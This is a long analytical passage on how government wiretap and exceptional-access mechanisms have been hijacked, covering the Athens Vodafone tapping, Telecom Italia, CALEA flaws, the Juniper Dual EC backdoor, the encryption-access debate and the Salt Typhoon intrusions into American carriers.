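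Even if Vodafone had been running the IMS, the intruders might have passed an audit with the same rootkit. The audit compares the requests in the IMS with the taps on the exchange's official list, and the intruders kept their numbers off that list. The Intercept therefore probably overstates the case when it describes the missing program as the opening they needed. Koronias told investigators that the rogue software worked whether or not the lawful system was active. He had an interest in believing that his company could not have prevented the break-in, but his claim fits the technical evidence.

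Buying the IMS would have helped less directly, by making it somebody's job to know what the RES was doing. That person could have noticed signs of the wiretapping. Vodafone's call logs might have shown that calls to the shadow phones kept coinciding with calls to or from the same group of officials. Costas Tsalikidis, who managed network planning at Vodafone, wrote in his notebook that autumn that certain antennas were overloaded for no clear reason. According to his brother, these turned out to be the antennas the wiretap system was using.

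Researchers disagreed slightly about what to emphasise. In *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who had worked with Matt Blaze during the Clipper dispute, drew lessons about both built-in wiretap facilities and the importance of logs and careful procedure. Blaze stressed the facilities, which he thought become attractive targets for abuse, as Spinellis reported in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*. The Athens evidence fits Bellovin's view better, because the built-in function and the lack of monitoring both mattered.

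The RES may not have been essential to the wiretapping. Intruders who could rewrite 29 blocks of a telephone switch's software without crashing it might also have been able to write their own code for copying calls. The RES saved them that work and gave them reliable code that Ericsson had already tested, but nobody knows whether they would have given up without it. The Athens case therefore shows that outsiders can run a dormant wiretap function for months, but not that an exchange without one would have been safe from these intruders.

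### Fines for Vodafone and a death in the company

In December 2006 ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million. It ruled that the company had failed to protect its network adequately and accused it of obstructing the investigation by not disclosing the surveillance system, according to The Register's *Vodafone fined €76m over Greek wiretap scandal* (2006). Another complaint was that Vodafone had shut the software down too soon for anyone to trace the hackers. Vodafone called the penalty "illegal, unfair and totally groundless" and said it would contest the decision at the Council of State, according to EDRi, a European digital rights group. In October 2007 the telecoms regulator fined Vodafone another €19.1 million for breaching privacy rules, according to Belic's *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping* (2007).

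The company therefore faced €95 million in penalties over the misuse of a function it had neither ordered nor used. Prevelakis and Spinellis thought that making scapegoats of operators would discourage them from reporting future intrusions. They have a point, but Vodafone was also punished for losing access logs during a criminal investigation, which was its own doing.

On 9 March 2005, the day after Koronias ordered the removal, Tsalikidis's mother found him dead at home in an apparent suicide. He was 38 and had been responsible for accepting Ericsson's software on Vodafone's behalf. About a month earlier, he had told his fiancée that leaving the company was "a matter of life and death". In 2006 a prosecutor found no sign of a crime against him but concluded that his death was causally linked to the wiretapping.

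His family did not accept this, and in 2012 they used new expert reports to persuade the authorities to reopen the case. An exhumation found no poison or drugs, but it found a broken bone in the neck, which can be a sign of strangulation. The first autopsy had described the bone as normal, and the Greek government argued that the exhumation itself could have caused the break. Two of the three coroners concluded that the cause of death remained unclear. The prosecutor closed the case again in 2014 without addressing the contradictions.

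In *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that this investigation was inadequate and violated the right to life, which includes a duty to investigate suspicious deaths. It awarded the family €50,000 in damages and €4,000 in costs. The judges did not find that anyone had killed Tsalikidis, and they treated suicide as one of several possible explanations. The Press Project's *Tsalikidis' doubtful suicide has been deemed a murder* reports that a third Greek investigation later concluded he was murdered. Even if that conclusion is right, it does not establish whether he had helped the tappers, discovered them, or done neither.

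### The case against American intelligence

Suspicion fell on the United States early. At the press conference in February 2006, ministers said the shadow phones had used four antennas in central Athens, covering an area with a radius of about two kilometres. The US embassy was in that area, but this was weak evidence by itself because a great many other buildings were too.

The purchase and use of the phones point much more strongly to US involvement. The Intercept, working with the Greek newspaper *Kathimerini*, obtained a confidential prosecutor's report from June 2015. Investigators had traced four of the shadow phones to a shop in Piraeus, the port near Athens, where someone had bought them under the name Markos Petrou. Somebody later moved the SIM card from one of them into a handset registered to the US embassy. Investigators connected the phone with more than 40 calls to or from embassy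 numbers, including those of the Marine guard and the FBI office. With another SIM card, the same phone had called two towns in Maryland near the NSA's headquarters.

The prosecutor's suspect was William Basil, a CIA officer who had worked at the embassy under diplomatic cover. The shop's manager looked at photographs of Basil and his wife and said his wife was known there. Basil had also once owned property in one of the Maryland towns. Proto Thema's *Ex-US embassy official charged in wire-tapping scandal* reported that in February 2015 an examining magistrate ordered the arrest of a former embassy official, identified as "William B.", on espionage charges. Statewatch's *Prosecutor wants US suspect to face trial for wiretapping* reported that a prosecutor also proposed putting Basil on trial.

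None of this amounts to a conviction. Basil's relatives say he loved Greece and would not have done it. Proto Thema's *John Kiriakou* (2025) describes him as the man who orchestrated the phone tapping, but that is the newspaper's assertion, not a court's finding.

The fullest account comes from a former senior US intelligence official who spoke anonymously to The Intercept. He said the NSA had installed the taps with the Greek government's approval, to watch for terrorists during the Olympics, and had promised to remove them afterwards. According to him, the agency turned them off, then secretly turned them on again without telling the CIA's station chief in Athens. ADAE's dates partly fit this account. Someone removed part of the software on 28 September 2004, after the Paralympics ended, and installed new software within a week.

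Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, support parts of the account. They show that NSA hackers broke into Greek communications providers while preparing for the Games. A 2012 presentation discusses how to exploit other countries' lawful intercept systems and lists Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt among the countries of interest. But the passages The Intercept quotes don't describe the Vodafone taps themselves. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment.

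The minister of public order said the tapping of state officials began before the Olympics, and press accounts of the 106 targets give the same timing. This is hard to reconcile with the official's claim that the taps were aimed at terrorists during the Games and at Greek leaders only afterwards. Even a government that had approved the operation would probably not have let a foreign agency listen to its own prime minister. Either the Greeks didn't know who was being tapped, or the official was wrong about the timing or the approval.

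Other theories point to people closer to the exchanges. Intracom Telecom, a company based in Athens, had written much of Ericsson's AXE software under contract for 15 years, so plenty of people in the city had the necessary skills. One of the compromised exchanges was on Intracom's main campus. Vodafone's visitor records were gone, so investigators had only Intracom's gate records, which would not show a visit by Intracom's own staff. The suggested motive, that the company wanted to know whether the new government would cancel its contracts, is guesswork. *Vodafone's 'tappers' named* (Smith, 2006) reported that in June 2006 ADAE accused five senior Vodafone technicians of installing the software. That was an allegation too, and it did not identify who was listening to the calls.

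These theories are compatible with American involvement. The anonymous official said about 70 per cent of the NSA's access to foreign systems depended on human help, and a former colleague of Basil's described him as the Athens station's best recruiter. Prevelakis and Spinellis, writing eight years before the arrest warrant, found no conclusive evidence of an insider and thought someone could have broken in remotely.

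The taps, the method and the use of the RES are well established. The link between one shadow phone and the embassy is strong evidence of American involvement, if the prosecutor's report describes the phone records correctly. The evidence for the NSA's role in this operation comes mainly from the anonymous official, and the evidence for the Greek government's consent comes from him and from unnamed Greek sources. If they are right about the consent, the first weeks were a less clear case of hijacking, since an ally was using the police's access with secret and illegal permission. The later taps on Greek leaders would still be a hijack, because the intruders had been let in for the Olympics and stayed on afterwards.

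## Further cases and the dispute over safe access, 2006–2018

In 2006, the year the Greek government made the Athens wiretaps public, a scandal also broke at Telecom Italia, Italy's largest telephone company. According to Abelson and colleagues, insiders there apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including politicians, judges, journalists and business leaders. The motive seems to have been money, possibly from blackmail. The scheme took much less skill than the one in Athens, which suggests that such abuse doesn't require the unusual conditions found there, where the intruders had rare skills and Vodafone gave no attention to the function they used.

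Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2014) write in *Lawful Hacking* that the Italian insiders abused the lawful intercept mechanism, which would make this a hijack by the company's own people. The figure of 6,000 is somewhat uncertain because both accounts are brief. The Italian newspaper story that Bellovin and colleagues cite has a headline about dossiers, so the insiders may have compiled files on some of these people without recording their calls.

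CALEA relies on a carrier employee to start each tap, which restrains the police but not the employee. In *CALEA II*, 20 security experts (Adida, Anderson et al., 2013) raised the same worry about a plan to extend wiretap duties to internet software. They thought only the largest developers could properly supervise the staff who controlled such a feature. They also pointed out that a company has to hide a wiretap from most of its employees, including those who watch for intrusions. This secrecy may help explain how the abuse in Italy went on for ten years.

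### Tests of American wiretap equipment

Bellovin and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they knew of no public evidence that anyone had broken into the switches that American carriers use for wiretaps. But researchers and the NSA had tested the technology, and the results were poor.

*Can They Hear Me Now?* (Sherr, Shah and colleagues, 2009) examined whether a target could spoil a tap delivered through the standard interface between American switches and the police. The interface sends call records over a low-capacity channel, which was adequate for ordinary telephone use in the early 1990s. Newer services, such as internet calls and mobile data, can generate records much faster than the channel can carry them. When the channel is full, it drops records without warning. The police's equipment also waits for a message on this channel before recording a conversation, so it can miss the conversation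 if that message is dropped.

A target could therefore overwhelm the tap without disturbing their own service or needing help from the person they were calling. Unlike encryption, which hides only what two people say, this method could also hide the fact that they spoke. It could disrupt taps on other people served by the same switch as well, because the taps share the channel.

The researchers measured how much traffic ordinary customers could generate and compared it with the most generous capacity that the standard recommends. They did not attack any real police system, because agencies keep their configurations secret. An agency with extra capacity might have handled more traffic, although the bottleneck could also lie inside the carrier's network. In *Weaknesses in CALEA Wiretaps*, Blaze said he knew of no criminals using such techniques, and noted that a target could not tell whether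 they were working.

This was a bypass, like most of the attacks on Clipper, and it gave outsiders no way to listen to anyone. Blaze was more bothered that the government had mandated the design in virtually every switch in the country without a meaningful security analysis. *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024) supports him with an account of a 2011 meeting at the FCC, which enforces CALEA. Landau asked staff there whether their oversight included threat modelling, the routine exercise of working out how someone might attack a system. They didn't understand the question for most of the meeting, and near the end they told her they had never thought about it.

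Other flaws would have helped a hijacker. Landau notes that one version of the American standard did not require any check on who was accessing the channels that carry the calls and records. In 2010 IBM researcher Tom Cross examined the design that the network-equipment maker Cisco used for tapping internet traffic, and found that unauthorised people could use it to intercept communications. The design had been public for several years by then, and Abelson and colleagues write that several European carriers had already installed insecure versions. Neither they nor Landau reports that anyone exploited the flaw.

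### Where the claim about the NSA's tests comes from

Opponents of wiretap mandates often cite a more alarming test. A 2013 post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, collected under *Entries Tagged "CALEA"*, makes the strongest claim, that every phone switch sold to the Defense Department had vulnerabilities in its surveillance system. Abelson and colleagues write, more carefully, that the NSA found security problems with all the switches submitted for testing. Bellovin and colleagues make a similar claim and cite a 2013 article by Landau.

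Landau later wrote that she heard this in 2011 from Dickie George, who had been the NSA's technical director for information assurance, the side of the agency that protects communications. He told her that several large manufacturers had submitted CALEA-compliant switches for testing, which was required before the Defense Department could use them, and that the agency had found security problems with every switch it tested.

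George was in a good position to know, and there is no obvious reason to doubt him. But the claim seems to rest on one conversation. Landau also co-wrote both *Lawful Hacking* and *Keys under doormats*, and Schneier co-wrote the second, so their repeating the claim doesn't independently confirm it. None of these accounts says how many switches the NSA tested, how serious the problems were, or whether the manufacturers fixed them before selling the switches.

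Unlike Schneier, Landau also does not say that the faults were in the wiretap function. Telephone switches run some of the largest programs in the world, so competent testers might find a fault in any switch, with or without CALEA. The story is therefore decent evidence that manufacturers were submitting insecure switches, but much weaker evidence that the wiretap function made them insecure.

### The surveillance records at Google

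In January 2010 Google announced that intruders, whom it traced to China, had broken into its systems, got into some Gmail accounts and stolen intellectual property. Three years later *The Washington Post* reported, citing current and former officials, that the intruders had also reached a database with years of information about American surveillance targets.

Spies and hackers had gone after such records before. Landau mentions that the hacker Kevin Poulsen got into the wiretap databases of Pacific Bell, a Californian telephone company, before CALEA existed.

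The Google case is rather different from the Athens case, though the two are often cited together. CALEA did not require a wiretap function in webmail, and the FBI was still asking for that extension in 2012. According to the *Post*'s sources, the intruders reached information about surveillance targets, which is different from using Google's systems to wiretap someone. Schneier's post makes the stronger claim that the intruders breached the system through which Google supplied surveillance data to the FBI.

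If the *Post*'s version is right, this was a hijack of the data that surveillance generates, and Congress could not have prevented it just by refusing to mandate wiretap functions. Any company that answers many court orders has to keep some record of them. It could keep the record offline or delete old entries sooner, but it can't comply with an order without knowing whom the order names.

### How someone changed the lock on Juniper's firewalls

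The Juniper case involved a mathematical weakness that gave access only to someone who knew a particular secret. Juniper Networks, an American company, made NetScreen firewalls, which guard the boundary of an organisation's network. They also run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices. This encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys.

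Since 2008 the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS, had included a random-number generator called Dual EC. Landau (2014), in *Under the Radar*, recounts its history. NIST recommended it in 2006, although it was much slower than the alternatives and nobody had explained how its designers chose two of its constants. Soon afterwards two Microsoft researchers showed that anyone who knew a certain relationship between the constants could predict the generator's output. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had pushed through a weakened standard, almost certainly this one, and NIST advised people to stop using it.

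The two constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve with a rule for adding points together. If s is a whole number, sP means P added to itself s times. Computing sP from s is easy, but working back from sP to s is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s, its state. If x(...) means the first coordinate of a point, each round has two steps:

- new state: s′ = x(sP)
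- output: x(s′Q), with 16 bits removed

Suppose an eavesdropper knows a number d for which P = dQ. She sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, which gives her a manageable list of candidates for the point s′Q. She then multiplies each candidate by d. For the correct candidate, the result is d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P, and the first coordinate of s′P is the generator's next state. She identifies the correct candidate by checking the list against a little more output, and can then calculate all of the generator's later output.

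She can't work out d from somebody else's P and Q. But if she chooses Q herself, she can pick a secret number e, set Q = eP, and easily calculate d from e. The generator's security therefore depends on who chose Q and whether they kept e.

Juniper's ScreenOS used its own Q instead of the one in NIST's standard. After the leaks in 2013, Juniper told customers this and said that ScreenOS also passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, which should have hidden the output from an eavesdropper. In December 2015, the company announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS. One change let anyone who knew a hidden password log in as an administrator, and another let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic.

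*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), by Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, explained how the second change worked. The researchers compared firmware versions and found that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q with a different one in 2012. They also found that, because of a programming error, ScreenOS had always skipped the second generator and used Dual EC's output directly. ScreenOS sent some of that output unencrypted at the start of each VPN connection. The 2008 release that introduced Dual EC had also lengthened this unencrypted value from 20 bytes to 32, enough for the attack to work. To test their explanation, the researchers put their own Q into the firmware and decrypted a VPN connection.

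The Juniper case is the clearest known example of an intruder taking over an existing means of secret access by changing the secret it depends on. The essential change to Juniper's VPN software was one constant, Q, whereas the Athens intruders had to write the equivalent of 6,500 lines of code to use Ericsson's wiretap function secretly. The new Q looked as random as the old one, and the firewalls worked normally with it for three years. The change also shut out anyone who had known the secret behind the old Q. Juniper's first repair restored the old Q, and the company later said it would remove Dual EC altogether.

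Landau wrote in 2014, before the Juniper discovery, that only the NSA held the key to the Dual EC backdoor. She may well have been right about the constant in NIST's standard. But holding the only key to that constant gives little protection if an intruder can replace it with one whose key they hold, and somebody had already done so at Juniper when she wrote.

The Juniper case was a hijack only if the backdoor was originally meant for someone else, and nobody has shown that it was. Juniper has not published evidence of how it chose its original Q. If it picked Q at random and no one knew d, no one could have used the backdoor until the intruder changed Q. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of Dual EC, and that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government. Neither claim establishes who, if anyone, could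 have used the original Q.

Dual EC may not have been necessary for the break-in, since someone who could edit Juniper's code could have planted a different backdoor, as someone did with the hidden password. But the password was extra code that a reviewer could recognise as suspicious, whereas Dual EC let the intruder hide a way to decrypt recorded traffic inside a number that was supposed to look meaningless.

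### The argument of *Keys under doormats*

Abelson and colleagues published *Keys under doormats* in July 2015, five months before Juniper's announcement. Most of its 15 authors had worked on the 1997 report against key recovery. They reconvened because FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron were again calling for guaranteed access to encrypted communications.

The report makes three main technical arguments. The first is that exceptional access would undo recent improvements in security. Companies were adopting forward secrecy, the practice of destroying each key after use, and the experts had already warned in 1997 that escrow would mean giving it up. They now also warned about authenticated encryption, which uses one key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An escrow agent who holds that key, or anyone who steals it, can forge messages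 as well as read them.

Their second argument concerns complexity. A new feature can interact with existing ones in ways that its designers don't foresee, and hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build this one. It would also be hard to test because the police would use it secretly. The best evidence comes from the 1990s, when export rules led companies to build deliberately weak encryption into web software. Many website operators kept the weak options to avoid losing visitors with outdated browsers. The resulting vulnerabilities were still turning up in 2015, about 15 years after the government relaxed the rules.

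The third argument, that keys to everybody's data would be a concentrated target, also dates from 1997, but the authors had new examples of organisations losing valuable secrets. In 2011 intruders stole the secret numbers behind the login tokens made by the security company RSA. More recently, others had taken personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which many federal agencies relied on. Security engineers would normally keep keys this valuable offline or split them among several holders, but the authors thought the police's demand for quick access would make both precautions impractical.

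The third argument seems the strongest, because the thief's reward grows with the number of people the key covers. The complexity argument is true, since every software feature adds some risk, but the report has no measure of how much this one would add. It also cites only three actual hijacks, those at Athens, Telecom Italia and Google. It calls them "a small but troubling number of cases", which is about right. Landau later wrote that by 2016 the intelligence community knew of other intrusions similar to Athens, but she gave no details.

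"Keys Under Doormats" suggests that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle to giving governments access to encrypted messages. If Britain and the United States can demand access to a messaging service, China can too, and the company has to decide which governments' orders to obey. The paper compares such access to making every aeroplane controllable from the ground, which would be useful during a hijacking but is so costly, complex and risky that nobody takes such proposals very seriously.

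### The police's case

Comey said the FBI wanted a "front door", with clear legal rules and court orders, and the FBI did not think this was asking for a weakness. He argued that companies should design access in from the start, because improvising it after the police arrive with a warrant is worse for security. The FBI's general counsel, Valerie Caproni, had told Congress in 2011 that investigators often served orders on companies that had no duty to be ready to carry them out. This complaint is serious because a company's design decision can make an order useless even when a judge has agreed that the police should read a suspect's messages.

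It is harder to say how often this happened. Bellovin and colleagues found that American wiretaps ran into encryption only 87 times between 2001 and 2011, and the police got past it every time. Landau elsewhere counts one failure. But *Lawful Hacking* concedes that the police don't seek orders for calls they know they can't intercept, so the official figures understate the problem.

The FBI's count of locked phones was also unreliable. In early 2018 it said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in a single year. That May it admitted counting many of them more than once. *The Washington Post* put the true figure at between 1,000 and 2,000, and even the lower number represents a lot of investigations.

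Bellovin and colleagues proposed that the police break into suspects' devices through flaws that already exist in the software, and report each flaw to the manufacturer. This avoids building a new way into everyone's devices, but the police would buy flaws in a market full of criminals, and other people could reuse their hacking tools. A small-town force might also lack the skill to do this.

### Ozzie's proposal and the National Academies' questions

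*Keys under doormats* had challenged governments to produce a concrete design. In April 2018, *Wired* described one that Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, had proposed for locked phones. The phone's maker would create a pair of keys, install the public one in every phone, and guard the private one in a vault. Each phone would use the public key to encrypt its owner's passcode and store the result.

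Police who had the phone and a warrant would make the phone display its encrypted passcode. They would send this to the phone's maker, which would check the warrant, decrypt the passcode and send it back. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently freeze it, so the police could read its contents but not alter them, and the owner would notice if the phone was ever returned.

This was a considerable improvement on Clipper. A thief who stole the private key could not read messages as they crossed the internet, because he would also need each victim's phone. Messages in transit would keep forward secrecy. Ozzie also had a good answer to the claim that no company could protect such a key. Phone makers already guard the signing keys for their software updates, and a thief with one of those could do immense damage.

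His critics replied that a maker uses its signing key only occasionally, but its staff might need the unlocking key many times a day to serve police forces worldwide. Each use is a chance for a mistake, a bribe or a forged warrant. Eran Tromer, a computer scientist then at Columbia University, found a subtler problem. A criminal who had stolen someone's phone could copy its encrypted passcode onto a decoy and let the police seize the decoy. The police would get the victim's passcode and type it into the decoy, which would transmit it to the criminal. Frankel and Yung had used a similar trick against Clipper by sending messages with another person's LEAF. A designer might be able to fix the flaw Tromer found, but it shows why experts wanted years of public testing before anyone deployed such a system.

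A suspect could also easily bypass the scheme by installing a separate app that encrypted his files with a key the phone's maker never had. Bellovin and colleagues observe that most criminals use ordinary products in the ordinary way, so Ozzie's system might have opened a great many phones while failing against the most careful suspects.

In February 2018 the US National Academies published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*, which discussed Ozzie's idea and two others. The committee that wrote it included cryptographers, former Justice Department officials, a state police investigator and Landau. The report set out eight questions to ask of any proposal for exceptional access, covering effectiveness, security, civil liberties, commerce, cost, existing law, other countries and oversight. It did not recommend for or against such access.

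The questions are useful because they stop either side from arguing about access in general, though some readers may find this approach evasive. The first is whether a proposal would give investigators readable data at the scale, speed and reliability they want, which depends largely on how many targets could bypass it. The second is how it would affect everyone else's security, which depends on how easily somebody could hijack it. A design can do well on one and badly on the other. Ozzie's requirement that the police physically have the phone, for instance, limits what a thief could do with a stolen key but doesn't stop a suspect from adding his own encryption.

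## Salt Typhoon and the FBI breach, 2024–2026

When the National Academies published its eight questions in 2018, the best-documented hijacks of police wiretap functions had happened in Greece and Italy. In the autumn of 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government had broken into several of the largest American phone and internet companies. The hackers might also have reached the systems those companies use to carry out wiretap orders. Microsoft named the group Salt Typhoon. Opponents of wiretap mandates saw the news as the disaster they had predicted for thirty years. They may be right, but officials have confirmed much less about the wiretap systems than many accounts suggest.

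### What the hackers took from the carriers

The White House counted eight American carriers among the victims in early December 2024 and nine by the end of the month, without naming them. *The Wall Street Journal* had already named AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds Charter, Windstream and the satellite company Viasat. T-Mobile noticed the hackers early, after months of looking for suspicious activity. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable. The company says the hackers got no customer data.

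It is hard to say how long the hackers were inside the other carriers. The FBI dates the campaign to 2019, while American and allied agencies wrote in a joint advisory that it had begun by 2021. Both dates refer to the worldwide operation, so they don't show when the hackers entered a particular company. American officials discovered the campaign only in 2024. That December, Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said that none of the affected companies had fully removed the hackers, according to Fortune (2024). On 28 December AT&T announced that it could no longer detect any state-backed hackers in its networks, as Fortune's *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) reported.

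The hackers spied on the conversations of fairly few people but collected records about many more. In August 2025 the FBI said the hackers had obtained more than a million call records and targeted the calls and texts of more than 100 Americans, including Donald Trump, according to *‘Salt Typhoon’ Chinese hacking campaign spreads to hundreds of firms* (Nusca, 2025). Senior FBI officials also said the hackers had stolen data from millions of Americans, according to Digital Watch's *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans’ data*. The first and last figures may be compatible, since one counts records and the other counts people, but neither is precise.

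The hackers' aim, as Neuberger described it, explains the gap between the two kinds of theft. In a report carried by Fortune (2024), she said officials believed the hackers wanted to find out who owned particular phones and then spy on the owners who were "government targets of interest". Many of the people affected were in the Washington and Virginia area. She did not believe the hackers had obtained any classified communications.

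The FBI's 2025 totals cover much more than phone companies. Brett Leatherman, the bureau's top cyber official, said the hackers had broken into at least 200 American companies and had victims in 80 countries. The FBI had also warned roughly 600 companies that the hackers had shown interest in them, though not necessarily broken in. The count for carriers alone has hardly changed, and Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, still put it at "at least nine" in November 2026.

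### In through the routers

The fullest official account of the hackers' methods is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), by the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. Agencies from twelve other countries also signed it. The agencies linked the operation to three Chinese companies that supply China's army and Ministry of State Security. China denies involvement.

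The hackers concentrated on routers, the machines that direct traffic within and between networks. They attacked the large backbone routers of major carriers and the ones at the edge, where a carrier's network meets its customers'. They mostly used flaws that were already public, and the agencies had not seen them use any zero-days, which are flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. One of the flaws had been public since 2018. Another, in Cisco's router software, let the hackers bypass the log-in page and create an administrator account, and they often combined it with a second flaw that gave them full control of the router. They got into some routers without using a flaw, because the username and password were both "cisco".

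Once the hackers controlled a router, they added their own addresses to its list of allowed addresses. They opened new channels for remote access and built tunnels that hid their traffic among the carrier's own. On some Cisco models, they ran their tools inside a small, separate Linux system that carriers rarely monitored closely. They also deleted logs.

The hackers tried to steal administrators' passwords so they could reach more machines. A router often checks a password with a central server using a protocol called TACACS+, which encrypts the exchange with a secret that the router and the server share. In at least one case, the router's settings stored this secret in a form that is easy to decode. The hackers recorded the log-in traffic with the router's own packet-capture tool, which engineers use to diagnose faults. Anyone with the recording and the secret could decrypt the passwords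 later, on another computer.

Many routers can also mirror traffic, or send a copy of it to another destination. The hackers spied using this feature, which engineers use for maintenance. Mirroring copies data roughly as a wiretap function copies a phone call, but carriers would have mirroring even without CALEA.

The advisory is good evidence of the group's usual methods but doesn't show how it entered AT&T or Verizon. It covers victims in many countries, and the activity it describes only partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. The agencies called the hackers' first point of entry "a critical information gap".

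They also recommended finding every foothold before removing any, because a partial clean-up warns the hackers. In some cases the hackers had broken into mail servers or administrators' accounts to check whether they had been detected. Vodafone Greece made much the same mistake in 2005 when it deleted the Athens software before the police could trace the phones.

### What happened to the wiretap systems

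Accounts of Salt Typhoon often merge three claims: that the hackers entered the carriers through the wiretap systems, that they copied data from those systems, and that they could start taps themselves. The evidence is much better for the copying than for the other two.

Officials have not confirmed that anyone entered through a wiretap system. The advisory's list of entry points includes routers, firewalls and remote-access products, but no intercept equipment. The idea seems to come partly from early guesses. Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, suggested that the hackers had attacked one of the intermediary companies that handle wiretap requests, but he inferred this from the wording of the *Journal*'s first sentence. Landau also thought an intermediary might have been the way in, and noted that no technical details were public. Two former officials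 told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old and insecure protocol that phone networks use to exchange instructions, though one of them said the hackers had used it for some early reconnaissance. The hackers may still have entered one of the carriers through its intercept system, but there is no positive evidence that they did.

The claim that they copied wiretap data has some official support. On 13 November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied some information "subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders. This could mean the requests themselves, with the targets' names or numbers, or records that the police had asked for, such as a suspect's call history. The phrase also doesn't specify which system the information came from.

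Newspapers went further, with the *Journal*'s unnamed sources saying that the hackers might have had access for months or longer to the systems that carriers use to answer lawful requests. SecurityWeek's *China’s Salt Typhoon Hacked AT&T, Verizon* reported that it was unclear whether this included the systems for foreign-intelligence surveillance. Later reports stated the access as fact. Nusca writes that the hackers got information from a system for court-authorised wiretaps, and *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon hacked at least 200 US companies* (2025) reports that they could see whom the United States was watching.

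The carriers didn't directly deny any of this. AT&T and Lumen declined to comment on the *Journal*'s story. AT&T later said that China had targeted "a small number of individuals of foreign intelligence interest", which is consistent with almost any account of the breach. T-Mobile's denial covered only its own customers. The hackers probably took some wiretap data, which would make this the same kind of hijack as the earlier intrusion at Google.

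The claim that the hackers could start taps is the weakest of the three. Officials have confirmed that the hackers obtained private communications, but the FBI and CISA did not say how. A wiretap function would be an obvious way to do it, but a hacker who can mirror the traffic on a carrier's routers may not need one. The *Journal*'s sources, in SecurityWeek's summary, said only that the hackers may have gained access to the wiretap systems.

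Someone with a stolen administrator log-in might have been able to start a tap. A carrier could check whether anyone did by comparing the taps that ran on its switches with the court orders it had received. If any American carrier has done this, the results are not public.

### Why a spy would want the list

Landau thinks the loss of the wiretap orders, if it happened, was about as bad an intelligence failure as putting Kim Philby in charge of the FBI's Russian counter-intelligence work. Philby was a senior British intelligence officer who secretly worked for Moscow. Her reasoning is sound, though the comparison sounds extravagant.

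Suppose China has ten agents in the United States and finds the phone numbers of three of them on a carrier's wiretap list. It now knows the FBI has discovered those three. It can call them home, or leave them in place and have them say misleading things on the phone. It also has more reason to trust the other seven and give them riskier work. Landau adds that China would learn which Russian and Iranian agents the Americans had found, so American intelligence would have to treat those cases as compromised too.

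Beijing would learn less than this from an incomplete list. The FBI can follow someone without tapping their phone, and an agent missing from AT&T's list may be on Verizon's. The biggest uncertainty is whether the hackers reached the foreign-intelligence orders, since Beijing would learn very little about its own spies from a list of taps on suspected drug dealers.

### Whether CALEA was to blame

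Landau writes that the breach "almost certainly occurred as a result of" CALEA. She published this on the day of the joint FBI and CISA statement and nine months before the agencies' technical advisory, so she was relying mainly on the *Journal*'s October story. She gives four ways in which the law appears to have made hacking easier:

- Carriers may deliver intercepted calls to the police over the internet, whereas the original plan was to use leased lines, which are easier to secure.
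- Automation has removed most of the people from the process, and a system is easier to hack than an employee is to corrupt.
- Carriers now store wiretap orders centrally. A mobile carrier's main subscriber database also marks the phones under surveillance, and when a customer roams, the other network learns of the order from that database.
- Small and medium-sized carriers often rely on intermediaries, which gives hackers more companies to attack.

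Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, told a House committee in April 2025 that CALEA's requirements had hardly changed since 1994, but the networks that must implement them had changed radically. He said that breaking into a phone company is now much like any other computer intrusion, so "something like Salt Typhoon was inevitable". *Arguing Against CALEA*, by Schneier, quotes this testimony. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Blaze also told the committee that a wiretap once required a human being but no longer does. Strictly, CALEA still requires a carrier's employee to activate each tap, but the employee only has to type commands.

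The usual reply is that the carriers simply had bad security. In the FCC's draft order *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), officials attributed the intrusions to publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses". Gallagher describes an earlier warning, a report that CISA commissioned and received in June 2022. It found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks and said that people could readily compromise them from anywhere in the world. CISA kept the report from the public for four years.

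A hacker may not need a wiretap function to do damage, as an example in Landau's article shows. In 1997 a teenager got into a telephone switch in Massachusetts that didn't require a password, and corrupted its data. Worcester's airport lost contact with its control tower and closed for six hours. The switch was insecure because its designers had assumed that only authorised people would reach it.

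The reply is strongest on the call records, which are most of what the hackers are known to have taken. Phone companies would keep these for billing even without CALEA. The reply is also fairly strong on the calls and texts, because the hackers could have copied at least some of them by mirroring traffic. It is weaker on the court-order data. Any company that conducts wiretaps has to keep some record of them, and Kevin Poulsen hacked into Pacific Bell's before CALEA existed. But Pacific Bell and its peers spread these records over a few work centres in each city, whereas a modern carrier manages its taps from one place.

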